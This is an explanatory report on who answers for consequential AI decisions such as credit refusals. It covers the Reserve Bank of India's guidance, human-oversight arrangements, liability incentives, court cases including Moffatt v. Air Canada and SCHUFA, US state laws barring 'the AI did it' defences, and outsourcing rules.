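# Who owns an AI decision: the deploying organisation's responsibility and the case for human final authority

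## What does it mean to say that an AI decision is the organisation's own?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a job, a loan, medical cover or a state benefit. These are consequential decisions, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions about people, whether it built the system or bought it. Often the deployer has bought the system, and a supplier (or vendor) builds, hosts or operates it on the deployer's behalf, perhaps on machines in another country.

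Regulators have begun to state a two-part principle about such decisions. First, the decision remains the deployer's own, whoever operates the system and wherever it runs. Second, a person should have final authority to refuse, change or reverse what the system proposes or has done, at least where the decision matters.

Suppose a lender sends each personal loan applicant's details to a supplier, whose model runs on the supplier's servers and returns a score from 0 to 1,000 for how likely the applicant is to repay. Anyone who scores 600 or more gets an offer automatically. For everyone else, the lender's software drafts a refusal, and an employee has to confirm it before the letter goes out. The employee sees the score but not how the model arrived at it. If an applicant who scored 580 asks who refused her, the answer could plausibly be the employee, the lender, the supplier or whoever trained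 the model.

### Ownership and final authority are separate claims

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank and bank supervisor, has published a report that holds deploying organisations responsible for AI decisions and calls for humans to have final authority. The *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), written by a committee of eight under the computer scientist Pushpak Bhattacharyya, proposes a framework for responsible AI in Indian finance, with seven principles, called sutras, and 26 recommendations. The committee wrote that deployers should remain "fully accountable for the decisions and outcomes" of their AI systems at any level of automation, and that "Accountability cannot be delegated to the model and underlying algorithm." It also wrote that AI should "defer to human judgment and citizen interest" and that "final authority should rest with humans, who should be able to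 override AI".

The two statements sit under different sutras, and the committee applied the one on ownership more strictly. It was willing to let autonomous systems handle routine or low-risk tasks without human oversight, which it called critical only at medium and high risk. It made no such exception for ownership, so a lender stays liable for what its autonomous systems do, as it would for any other operational risk.

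The committee's proposals were not binding, but the central bank has since taken up both parts. In guidance of 3 December 2026, RBI told lenders that they remain accountable for the outcomes of outside models and that people should be able to intervene in, override, suspend or deactivate AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). RBI also treats the two parts unevenly. A lender stays accountable even when the supplier discloses too little about the model, but RBI declined to prescribe uniform standards for human oversight, as reported in Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. The whole document is guidance and sets no compliance date.

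An organisation can own a decision that no person reviewed. The example lender does so whenever its software automatically sends an offer. If the score was wrong and the borrower defaults, the lender bears the loss, and it would not succeed in claiming that the contract was void because no employee had read the file.

A person can review a decision that nobody owns. Suppose the employee who confirms a lender's refusals works for a staffing agency, confirms three hundred a day, and has instructions only to check that the forms are complete. When a refused applicant complains, the lender tells her that the score came from the supplier. The supplier replies that it only sells the score and that its customers decide how to use it. The employee followed the procedure. A person reviewed the refusal before it took effect, but nobody has to explain or correct it. In *AI decision-making*, the consultant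 Guy Pearce told Bonderud that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability."

Bonderud gives the example of a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode that killed a motorcyclist in April 2024 while the driver, who was supposed to supervise, was looking at a phone. Police arrested the driver, but Bonderud points out that one could also make a case against Tesla, the safety regulator or the people who wrote the software. The driver's duty to supervise did not settle who else should answer for the crash.

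### The line from IBM

Many people encounter the demand for human authority in two sentences on a page that looks typewritten: "A computer can never be held accountable" and "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The page is usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual.

The evidence for that is thin. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the software developer Willison (2025) gathers what is known. The Twitter user @bumblebike posted the image in February 2017 and said that it came from internal IBM training in 1979. Somebody had found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. When Jonty Wareing wrote to the IBM Corporate Archives, an archivist searched several times and could not find it. The failed search is weak evidence against the page, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody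 archived.

There is little other evidence for the attribution. Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) expresses confidence that its writer heard the principle while studying computer science, which is some evidence that the idea is old but not that the page is genuine. Bonderud's article on IBM's website credits the line to "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no source, so this looks more like repetition than confirmation. The archivist called the missing item a presentation, so even "manual" may be wrong. The attribution could well be right, but it rests on one image and the word of the person who posted it.

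The line's conclusion, that a computer must not make a decision because it cannot answer for one, follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. Ownership separates the two roles, because the lender can answer for every offer its software sends out even though no person made it. The case for human final authority therefore needs further reasons, for instance that people catch errors the system misses, or that an applicant is entitled to have a person consider her case.

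### Four things "own" can mean

Calling a decision the lender's own could mean several things, which people tend not to distinguish in ordinary talk. This happens even with the IBM line, where the description of the image on Book and Sword has "responsible" but the page has "accountable".

The most basic meaning is attribution, which is treating an act or output as the act of a particular person or organisation. The refusal letter is the lender's refusal, just as a Canadian tribunal treated what a chatbot told an Air Canada customer as the airline's own statement. Attribution comes before any question of fault. A refusal is still the lender's when it is lawful, as most are, and the lender owes nobody anything for it.

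Legal liability is about who must pay or face a penalty when something goes wrong. Several parties can share it, and they can shift the cost by contract. If the supplier promises to reimburse the lender for claims over faulty scores, the supplier pays, but the refusal is still the lender's decision.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and put it right. The RBI committee took its definition from an international standard, which describes an obligation to account for one's actions, accept responsibility and disclose results openly. For the lender, this means giving the applicant real reasons, reopening her file if the data were wrong, and showing the supervisor how it uses the score. The lender can have these duties even when no court would award damages.

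The committee also separated the customer's claim from the supervisor's response. It wanted lenders to compensate customers in full for losses that AI causes. But a lender that had kept up the prescribed safeguards, such as independent audits and incident reports, should get a chance to correct a first failure before full supervisory action. Repeated breaches or gross negligence would end that leniency. The committee argued that punishing every mistake would discourage useful AI. The leniency does not directly reduce the customer's claim, because a lender can owe compensation for an error even if the supervisor imposes no penalty.

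Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. It depends on what people knew and what they could have done, so it can fall on individuals rather than on the lender itself, such as an engineer who hid a known flaw or a manager who set a quota that left no time to read files. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation as such can be blameworthy. The ownership claim does not depend on resolving that dispute, because it is mainly about attribution and accountability, and organisations are routinely held accountable for decisions attributed to them.

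### The chain behind one refusal

In the simplest version of the example, the supplier trained the model, owns the servers and sells the score. Often separate companies do these things, so the chain of suppliers is longer.

| Party | Part in the refusal | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model on past loans | The training data and what the model predicts |
| Supplier | Runs the model and sells the score | The version in use and what customers learn about it |
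| Cloud host | Rents out the servers | Availability and security, but not how the model scores people |
| Deployer (the lender) | Buys the score and refuses the loan | Whether to use the score, and for what |
| Reviewer (the employee) | Confirms the refusal | The single case, if the lender lets her |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Supplies her details and receives the letter | Errors in her own data, if she learns of them |

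The RBI committee described how these links blur responsibility. If a credit model treats a group unfairly because its training data represented that group poorly, people can blame the lender, the developer or the company that provided the data. Suppliers also have subcontractors, and lenders can see even less of what the subcontractors do. The applicant normally has a relationship only with the lender.

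Responsibilities are also divided within the lender. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (June 2026) distinguishes a model's developer, owner, validator and approver. It defines the "model owner" as an individual or function that keeps the model's design and documentation in line with its intended use. Owning a model in this sense is different from being responsible for the refusals it produces. The draft places accountability for outcomes on the regulated institution itself.

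### Where the person stands

Human involvement in AI decisions is usually described in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the running system and can step in, but does not approve each decision. Humans over the loop set the system's purpose and limits and review its results in aggregate.

Writers use these phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining the first two by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or alter them. The difference shows when the employee goes home sick. If the lender requires her confirmation, the refusals pile up unsent, but if it gives her an hour to object and then sends them, they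 all go out. An older scale of automation places approval and a timed veto on neighbouring steps, as if one were slightly more automatic than the other. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between them, and the sick-day example suggests they are right.

They count what this report calls "over the loop" as a form of "on the loop", because people who set limits in advance or review the logs each week are also correcting a process that runs without them. A separate term is still useful because someone who reviews only aggregates can change future refusals, but not in time to help an applicant who is refused today.

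One lender can use all three arrangements at once. Its employee is in the loop for refusals. A risk manager is on the loop, watching the automatic offers on a dashboard and able to halt them. The credit committee is over the loop because it chose 600 and reviews default rates every quarter.

These terms describe a person's position, and a person can hold that position without doing much. Baum and Laux treat a compulsory sign-off as in the loop however routine it has become, but they add that effective oversight also requires information, ability and authority. A decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement, even if a person formally signs it. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The example employee, who sees a number and a confirm button, is therefore in the loop, but the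 refusals she confirms may still be solely automated. The legal boundary is a separate question, and the EU's highest court has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

For this reason, surveys need careful reading. Of 612 institutions that RBI's supervisors surveyed in 2025, 127 were using or developing AI, and 28% of those 127 relied on human-in-the-loop mechanisms. But the RBI committee's glossary defines the phrase as involving human expertise in the AI lifecycle, particularly during training and deployment, which would include someone who labels training data. The share of institutions where a person approves each decision might be much lower than 28%, and the share where a person can change the outcome might be lower still.

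### What the lender chose

It is tempting to say that the supplier's model refused the applicant. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution are four different things, and the distinction fits the lender well. The supplier delivered a prediction, the number 580. It became a recommendation to refuse because the lender had set a cut-off of 600. The employee's confirmation made it a decision, and the letter carried it out. Everything after the number happened under rules that the lender wrote:

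- It decided to buy a score at all, from this supplier, and to use it for personal loans.
- It set the cut-off. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 70 of them score between 600 and 619. Moving the line to 620 refuses those 70, although nothing in the model has changed.
- It decided who gets a review. Here an employee looks at refusals and nobody looks at offers. Reviewing only the scores near the line would have been another option.
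- It settled what the employee sees, how long she has, and whether she may override the score, that is, depart from it.
- It decided what happens to a complaint, and whether complaints ever lead it to reconsider the tool.

Under the central bank's June draft, too, how a lender uses a tool matters more than what the tool is. A spreadsheet that calculates loan prices may be only a basic mathematical tool, but RBI wanted a lender to govern it as a model once the lender used it to set the rates customers pay. The final guidance has a narrower definition that excludes purely rule-based tools, possibly including the spreadsheet, though Mint reports that lenders must still apply suitable controls to such tools where they are material to the business.

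The list supports ownership less strongly in some cases than in others. A small lender may accept the supplier's suggested cut-off because it has no data of its own to set a better one, which is still a choice, though a limited one. Ownership is harder to show when the model is updated. The June draft warns of changes in a model's behaviour that come from the provider. After such a change, an applicant who would have scored 610 last week could score 590 this week and be refused instead of receiving an offer, although nobody at the lender had decided anything in between. But the lender had earlier decided to rely on a score that someone else could alter. It had also decided whether the supplier must announce updates and whether anyone tests a new version before it reaches applicants.

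## Why should the organisation answer for what its system decides?

The lender's choices are one reason to treat the refusal as its own. But the supplier and the company that trained the model made choices too, so choice alone does not explain why the applicant should hold the lender responsible. Lawyers, legislators and campaigners have offered several other arguments. Some are about whose decision it is and others are about who should bear the losses it causes, and a person could consistently accept one kind and reject the other.

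### Acting through a tool

Under an old legal maxim, whoever acts through another acts personally. If the lender sends an employee to sign a contract, the lender has signed it. The maxim belongs to the law of agency, which governs what one person does on behalf of another. But a principal can sometimes escape a deal by showing that the agent had no authority to make it and that the other side had no good reason to think otherwise. If software were an agent in this sense, the lender could claim that it had not authorised the model to make an absurd offer.

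Some courts have ruled that out by treating software as a tool. On his blog, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman quotes a British Columbia judge who held that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." The judge was agreeing with a passage in Sookman's own textbook, where he reasons that a program has no will of its own, so the intention behind its results comes from the people who program and use it. On this view, a tool cannot exceed its authority, so the lender is as responsible for the absurd offer as for the sensible one, though it may have other defences, such as showing that the customer knew the offer was a mistake.

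The tool view fits a spreadsheet better than it fits a model that learned its own rules from past loans. Nobody at the lender intended this applicant to score 580, but the lender did intend to refuse anyone who scored below 600, whatever the reason for the score. That general intention is probably enough to make the refusal the lender's decision, but it is much weaker evidence that the lender was at fault.

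### Choice, benefit and authority

The argument from choice is a good answer to a lender that claims it had no part in the refusal. But if responsibility depended on choice alone, the applicant would have to find out who in the chain had chosen what before she could know where to complain.

A second argument is that the deployer should answer for the system because it benefits from it. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, reports that a Californian campaign group supported the bill on the grounds that those who gain from AI should also accept its risks. The lender saves on salaries and answers customers faster. But the supplier earns a fee, and borrowers who get a quick loan gain too.

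Benefiting from a system is a better reason for an organisation to bear the losses from its errors than for treating the system's decisions as the organisation's own. A lender that profits from automating ten thousand decisions should not leave the losses with the few people the system gets wrong, even if nobody was careless. But a welfare agency whose new system turned out to cost more than the clerks it replaced would still be responsible for the system's refusals.

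The argument from authority is the best one for attributing the decision to the organisation, because it identifies a single party and does not depend on how the model works. Only the lender can refuse this loan, because it holds the licence and would be the other party to the contract. Similarly, a benefits agency holds a power that the legislature gave to it, not to its software company. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to people in licensed occupations, who must meet every requirement of the occupation when they provide services through generative AI.

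This argument does not cover every case. An airline needs no special power to answer a question about refunds, so its responsibility for a wrong answer presumably comes from having given that answer to its own customer on its own website. Authority also does not settle who finally pays. In Mobley v. Workday, a US court allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim against a supplier as the employers' agent.

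Finally, software has no assets, and no court can usefully punish it. A judge cannot make a credit model repay anyone, and banning it from the industry would not punish it. This rules out the software as the responsible party but leaves the lender, the supplier and the employee. Software has no assets under current law, but a legislature could give it legal personality and make somebody fund it. The California committee quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warned that such ideas could let those who profited from AI avoid liability for the harm it does. For example, a lender might put a small sum in the model's account and treat that as the most it could lose. The lack of assets is therefore partly a reason not to make software a defendant.

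### What happens when a firm can shift half the blame

The California Senate Judiciary Committee put most weight on incentives. Liability compensates people who are hurt, and the prospect of it gives firms a reason to take care beforehand. How much care is worth taking depends on what it costs and what it prevents. The American judge Learned Hand gave a simple rule in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is worth taking if

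B < PL,

where B is the cost (or burden) of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. PL is therefore the expected harm.

Suppose the lender could spend 60,000 a year to test each new version of the supplier's model on old loan files before using it. Without the test, there is a 10% chance each year that a faulty version will wrongly refuse enough people to cause losses of 1,000,000, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 a year. If the test would prevent all of that loss, everyone taken together would be better off by an expected 40,000 a year.

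A lender that must answer for the whole loss will pay for the test. Now suppose it can shift half the blame. Its own expected bill without the test falls to 50,000, which is less than 60,000, so the test is no longer worth its while. The expected harm is still 100,000. In general, a lender that bears a share s of the loss will take care only if

B < s × PL,

and with these numbers s has to be above 0.6.

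It matters who bears the other half. If the lender can assign it to the software, it actually falls on the refused applicants, who had no way to test anything. If it goes to the supplier, the supplier also faces an expected bill of 50,000 and will not pay 60,000 to run the test alone either. But the two companies could split the cost, since each would rather pay 30,000 than face an expected bill of 50,000. Companies that already have a contract can plausibly reach such a deal, but neither the applicants nor the software can take part in one.

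The example is less simple in practice. If the test only cut the chance of harm from 10% to 5%, it would save 50,000 and would not be worth 60,000 even to a lender that bore the full cost of the harm. A lender that is fully liable in law may also pay for only part of the harm. If only half of the wrongly refused applicants discover the mistake and claim, the lender's expected bill is 50,000 again, even without a legal defence. I suspect this matters more in lending than any courtroom argument, because people refused a loan rarely learn whether the score was right.

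There is also an incentive argument for placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which may be the supplier. If the supplier could fix the fault for 20,000, that would be better than every lender paying for tests. Making the lender answer to the applicant can still lead to the cheaper fix if the lender can demand it in the contract, but a small lender buying from a very large supplier may not be able to.

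This argument and the one from benefit lead to different results when a precaution costs more than the expected losses it would prevent. If the test cost 120,000, skipping it would not be careless by Hand's rule, so a law that requires proof of carelessness would leave the applicants with their losses. Under the argument from benefit, the lender should still compensate them because it profits from the system.

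### The computer as a defence

For at least half a century, companies have tried to blame the computer. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in 1972, an insurer tried to undo its computer's reinstatement of a policy. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told the insurer's local agent about the accident. The agent sent the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

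By the following Monday, 6 October, the claims staff knew about the accident and doubted that Bockhorst was covered. They told the head of the division that handled the cheque. The computer, which had none of this information, reinstated the policy with effect from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. The company posted the notice on 10 October but did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that he was not covered.

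State Farm had a right to refuse cover for the earlier accident, and under Kansas law it could waive that right only intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. It argued that it had not waived the right, because the reinstatement was the unavoidable product of a computer. The court disagreed. It treated "one hand of the company" as knowing what the other hand knew, and wrote of the machine, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." It also found that the reinstatement was avoidable, because the agent could have supplied the missing facts.

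That line has made Bockhorst popular with people who write about AI, but the court's reasoning was narrower. The court traced the reinstatement to mistakes by State Farm's own staff and treated what they knew as what the company knew. The computer did what its programmers had told it to do. A court could follow Bockhorst and still hesitate to hold a company responsible where a model learned an unexpected pattern, every employee did their job, and nobody knew of the problem until customers complained.

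A computer failure can sometimes excuse an organisation. In *Port City State Bank v. American National Bank*, an appeal court upheld a judgment for a bank that had failed to give notice of two unpaid cheques in time and blamed a computer malfunction. The bank relied on a provision of US commercial law that excuses delays caused by events beyond a bank's control if the bank has been diligent. This defence concerns the bank's own care and control, as it would after a power cut, and does not imply that the computer was responsible for giving notice.

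The best-known recent case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal dispute over a fairly small sum. Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt booked at full price and applied within days, but the airline refused. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had provided the link.

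Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission and wrote that it "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In the decision, the separate-entity claim is Rivers's reading of an argument the airline had not explained, though news reports, and later the California committee, presented it as the airline's own words. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

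Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so it was not enough that the chatbot's answer counted as Air Canada's. The airline also had to have been careless, and Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees. If Air Canada had shown that it took reasonable care over the chatbot, it might have owed nothing, even though the wrong answer would still have counted as its own.

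Moffatt is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles most British Columbia small claims of up to 5,000 dollars, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Bridges (2024), in *Air Canada's Chatbot case*, compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court. On a lawyers' mailing list, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but worth discussing because similar decisions would follow. Air Canada also offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. According to a post on Barry Sookman's blog, the airline might have described the chatbot's training and testing and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. The same post mentions a report that the chatbot was not built with AI. If so, Moffatt shows that companies answer for ordinary automated text, which few people doubted, but offers much less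 guidance on models that compose their own replies.

### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian tax case had the opposite outcome. Joseph Pintarich owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, of which about 335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer handling the request typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated December 2014, said the tax office would accept 839,115.43 dollars by the end of January and described this as a payout figure that included interest. The officer had not read the letter before it was sent. Pintarich relied on it, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. In May 2016, the tax office cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

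The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) rejected, by two judges to one, Pintarich's argument that the office had already decided to cancel most of the interest and could not decide again. All three judges read the letter as he did, as a promise that the payment would clear the whole debt. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and express it through an outward act. The officer had agreed to a date for payment but had reached no conclusion about cancelling the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority. Nobody else had considered it, so the majority found that no decision had been made. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought that a letter would not often differ from what the official had actually concluded.

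Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision was becoming "an artefact of the past", and that the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with automated systems. He proposed asking whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, because dog catchers have no power to tax. This letter passed because it came from an officer with authority over the request and Pintarich had no reason to doubt it. Kerr compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and signs it unread when it comes back with an error. He also doubted that such cases would be rare.

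Kerr's view seems the better one when software writes the letters. If an organisation can disown a letter because nobody thought about its contents, it can disown more letters by having its staff think less. The Tax Institute (2018) published a complaint that the finer points of what counts as a decision do not help anyone run a modern tax system. It also reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. According to Accountants Daily, the tax office later explained that the officer could not have customised the letter's text or its interest calculation. I think this makes the office's position less sympathetic, because the office had chosen the template.

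The case is still narrower than it looks. Everyone accepted that the letter came from the tax office, but the parties disputed whether the office had used a particular statutory power. It could use that power only when satisfied of certain things, and there was no sign that the officer had been. Pintarich's lawyers also tried to argue on appeal that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on, but the court ruled that they had raised these points too late. A private lender that sends an unintended offer would probably get little help from Pintarich, because in contract law the letter's effect depends mostly on how a reasonable recipient would understand it.

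The majority's test is more troubling for public agencies. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (AUSPUBLAW, 2018) summarises it as requiring both a mental process and an objective expression of that process for a decision to be valid. Under a literal reading, a fully automated refusal would not be a decision. That could help an agency withdraw a generous letter or a citizen resist an automated demand. The majority said that their general statement might not suit every issue. Legislatures can also settle the matter in advance, and Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names that treats a computer program's decisions as the agency's own.

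### Legislating against the defence

Two US states have barred defendants from blaming AI, starting with Utah in 2024. Under the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*, a business that breaks a consumer protection law enforced by the state's consumer division cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it. Legislators re-enacted the rule in 2025 and amended the chapter containing it again in 2026.

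The Utah rule is narrow. The Utah Code now defines generative AI as a trained system that simulates conversation with a consumer and produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight. The rule does not cover the example lender's scoring model, which does not converse, but it might cover a chatbot that explained the refusal to the applicant. Air Canada's chatbot may also have fallen outside the definition if its answers were scripted. Excluding scripted programs hardly matters in practice, because a company that blames one would have to overcome cases like Bockhorst.

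California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is broader. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). Its definition of AI is wide enough to include a credit model, and the rule binds both the lender and the supplier.

Under the law, the person suing still has to prove every part of her case, and the defendant keeps its other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The final text also expressly allows evidence that someone else was at fault, which two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried an earlier version would exclude. If an applicant sued the lender for refusing her, the lender could try to show that it would have refused her anyway because of her income, that nobody could have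 foreseen the error, or that the supplier had released an untested update.

AB 316 may not change much. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had succeeded by blaming an autonomous AI, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada. In the earlier example, AB 316 stops the lender from shifting half the loss to the software, which would leave the applicants to bear it. The lender can still shift half to the supplier if the supplier really was at fault. That seems right, but it means the lender may still decide that the 60,000 test isn't worth buying. The foreseeability defence is harder to assess. A defendant can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself but can still argue that nobody could have known what it would do, and a determined lawyer could make the two arguments sound very similar.

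### The responsibility gap

A serious philosophical argument supports the second plea. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. This works well enough with ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual how the machine will behave, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. You are responsible if you burn your house down while using a candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

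Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. His examples include a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator did not tell it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors. In Matthias's view, nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible for what it does, and this is the responsibility gap. He thought that society could close the gap by giving up such machines, but that this was unrealistic.

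In the deployer's defence, one could object that it is unfair to blame people for an output they could not have foreseen. This objection has force for individuals. An employee who confirms a refusal but could not have known that the model had gone wrong does not deserve blame for the error. Naming her as the responsible human would only hide the gap in responsibility by blaming the person with the least control. The same may be true of an engineer who tested the model properly and missed something that nobody else would have found.

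The objection is weaker for the organisation, partly because an organisation can foresee errors without foreseeing which ones. In a footnote, Matthias granted that one might predict a machine's behaviour statistically, for example that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, but he dismissed this as no guarantee against errors and therefore no use for assigning responsibility. That dismissal is too quick for an organisation that makes thousands of decisions. Suppose the lender's tests show that 3% of refusals are mistaken. If it refuses 1,000 people, it should expect to wrong about 30 of them. It cannot predict which 30, but it can decide whether that rate is acceptable, offer a way to appeal and set money aside. If it goes ahead on these terms, it has knowingly accepted the errors.

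Matthias's premises also fit lending less well than his own examples. Much of his argument concerns machines that keep learning while in use. A lender can require a fixed version of the model and test each change before it takes effect, which gives it some of the control that the lift's operator lacked. He also assumed that we cannot do without such machines, and mentioned planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis. But lenders can do without a particular credit model: they could use a simpler one or go back to reading files, at a higher cost. A deployer that had a workable alternative and chose the less predictable tool has little ground to complain that the tool was unpredictable.

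Another reply is that responsibility involves more than blame. Neither attribution nor accountability depends on blame, and even compensation does not always require someone to be at fault. For most of the paper, Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, so a doubt about blame becomes a doubt about liability as well. But he also noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Making the deployer pay is another way to spread it, since a lender can buy insurance or charge all its borrowers slightly more. The lender is usually much better placed to do this than the applicant.

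Still, this does not close the gap entirely. Where the law requires fault, as it did in Moffatt, an organisation that took every reasonable precaution may owe nothing for an error that nobody could have anticipated, leaving the person harmed to bear the loss. Legislators could close that part of the gap by imposing liability without fault, but then a small lender might pay heavily for a flaw that its supplier had introduced and concealed. I suspect that unforeseeable errors are rarer than defendants would claim, and that the same error rarely stays unforeseeable for long. After Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer in February 2023, for example, the airline could not have told the next customer that the error was unforeseeable.

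## Does responsibility move when a supplier runs the system, or runs it abroad?

Suppose the example lender closes its credit department and hands the whole process to the supplier, which scores the applicants, applies the cut-off and sends the letters from an office in another country. Financial supervisors were familiar with such arrangements long before machine learning, because banks have for decades paid other companies to process cheques, run call centres and keep records. Supervisors allow the supplier to take over the work but still hold the lender responsible for it.

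### What a bank can and cannot hand over

In the United States, a 1962 statute allowed supervisors to examine work that a bank outsourced as if the bank had done it on its own premises. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank supervisors restated the principle in their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* of June 2023. A bank that uses another company must still make sure that the work is sound and complies with the law, including consumer protection and fair lending law. The agencies expect closer oversight of suppliers whose work is critical to the bank, but the bank remains just as responsible for the work of the others.

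The document is guidance, so a bank does not break the law merely by departing from it. But the laws behind it are binding, and supervisors have enforced them against banks for their suppliers' misconduct. In July 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in its first public enforcement action, ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million to some two million customers. Call-centre companies working for the bank had misled people into buying credit card extras such as payment protection.

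The European Union has a similar rule in its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Under Article 28, financial firms that buy in information technology services "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their obligations under both the Act and financial services law generally. A lender's responsibility under the article therefore extends beyond outages and cyberattacks, which most of the Act deals with.

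The Act also lets EU authorities designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, inspect it and penalise it if it refuses to cooperate. In November 2025 they designated the first group, which included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Designation gives the supplier new duties without changing those of the banks that rent its servers.

Supervisors have since applied the rule to AI. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates the EU's insurance supervisors, said in an August 2025 opinion that insurers are responsible for the AI systems they use, whether they built or bought them. RBI's December 2026 guidance applies the same rule to lenders.

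The rule makes sense because a bank's duties come with its licence, and most suppliers have no licence. If responsibility followed the work, the duty to lend fairly would disappear when the bank outsourced its scoring, because nobody ever imposed that duty on the supplier. A bank could then escape any of its duties by paying an unlicensed company to do the work.

But the rule covers only what the supervisor can demand of the bank, not whether the applicant has a claim against the supplier. It also applies only to licensed organisations, and an employer that buys hiring software doesn't need a licence. Courts have had to work out suppliers' liability to applicants and the responsibility of unlicensed organisations from laws that legislators wrote for other situations.

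### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that collects data on how people pay their bills and sells credit scores to banks. After SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, a bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice.

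The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. In OQ's case, SCHUFA's scoring was fully automated, but it was the bank that refused the loan, perhaps with an employee's involvement. On a narrow reading of Article 22, neither company had made a solely automated decision.

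The Court rejected that reading in its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. The calculation was automated, since SCHUFA was profiling people from their data. The Court of Justice also accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient, and so held that the score itself had a serious enough effect on OQ. A credit agency therefore takes an automated decision by producing a score, provided that the company receiving it "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

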